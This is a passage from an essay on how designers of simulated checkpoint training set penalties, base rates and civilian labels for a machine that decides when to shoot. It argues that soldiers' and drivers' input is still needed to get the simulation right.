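Suppose the designer simulates a checkpoint and takes away *a* points for each bomber the machine lets through and *b* points for each harmless driver it shoots. With enough practice, the machine should learn to fire when the probability that a driver is a bomber is above *b* / (*a* + *b*), as in the formula for the captain facing the F-4s. The designer chooses *a* and *b*, and also the behaviour of the simulated drivers from which the machine learns to estimate that probability.

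She might set *a* at 20 and *b* at 1, so that the machine fires when the probability that a driver is a bomber is above about 5%. Real bombers are rare, so she makes one simulated driver in ten a bomber to give the machine enough practice. She assumes that all bombers and 5% of harmless drivers ignore every warning. Among 1,000 simulated drivers, 100 bombers and 45 harmless people ignore the warning. The machine learns that a driver who ignores the warning has a 69% chance of being a bomber, and it shoots because this is above the 5% threshold.

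On a real road where one driver in 10,000 is a bomber, the figure would be about 0.2%. By the designer's own values, the machine should hold fire on all of these drivers unless it has other evidence. She can correct for the extra bombers in her simulation if she knows how common bombers are on real roads. She also has to know how often harmless drivers ignore a warning, and why. If her simulated drivers always brake when they hear a shot, the machine will learn that anyone who speeds up is attacking, and it will shoot harmless drivers who are trying to get away.

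Self-play could improve the simulated bombers, because a program rewarded for getting a bomb through might discover disguises that no soldier has met. Self-play would be much less useful for simulating civilians, who aren't trying to win anything. A program rewarded for getting home safely would learn what the soldiers' laser means and stop every time, unlike a tired driver who has never seen such a laser.

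The designer also decides who counts as a civilian. In a simulation of the girl with the goats, the machine would lose points for shooting her if the designer had labeled her a civilian, but it might gain points if she were labeled an enemy scout, because her death would keep the team hidden. The snipers' refusal to shoot her did not depend on that label.

### Whether anyone still has to ask soldiers

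There is a good case for leaving soldiers out. Their records contain mistakes, their explanations may be inventions, and they seldom learn whether the people they spared were harmless. In a simulator, a machine could learn the truth after every encounter, including those in which it held fire. It might find better ways to wait or to get a second look, just as Heron's program found attacks that pilots do not practise. Soldiers also have no special authority over what a civilian's life is worth. A government could set the penalty openly, lawyers could define the protected groups, and engineers could check the simulated drivers against traffic cameras.

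This argument is strongest for recognising threats, where the designer can label the right answers, and weaker for everything that has to be in the simulator before practice begins. Even for dogfights, which have a clear winner, Lockheed Martin's team used pilots' advice on what to reward. For a later missile-evasion program, Air Force test pilot students defined the scenario and helped shape the training, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The AI then flew billions of simulated missions based on their scenario.

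A checkpoint simulator would need more of this help. Traffic cameras can show how often drivers fail to stop, but few will have recorded what people do when a soldier points a laser at them. Soldiers have seen how drivers react, and the drivers could explain what they thought was happening. A designer who asks neither group will probably have to rely on her own guess.

Her questions would at least be easier to answer. She could show a sergeant recordings of the machine at work and ask him to stop them whenever it did something wrong, much as engineers tested the Pilot's Associate, rather than ask him to explain his judgment. He might object that a simulated driver behaved oddly, that the machine fired too soon, or that it took a shot he thought wrong even though the law allowed it and the scoring rewarded it. In that last case, the engineers would have to decide whether to change the scoring.
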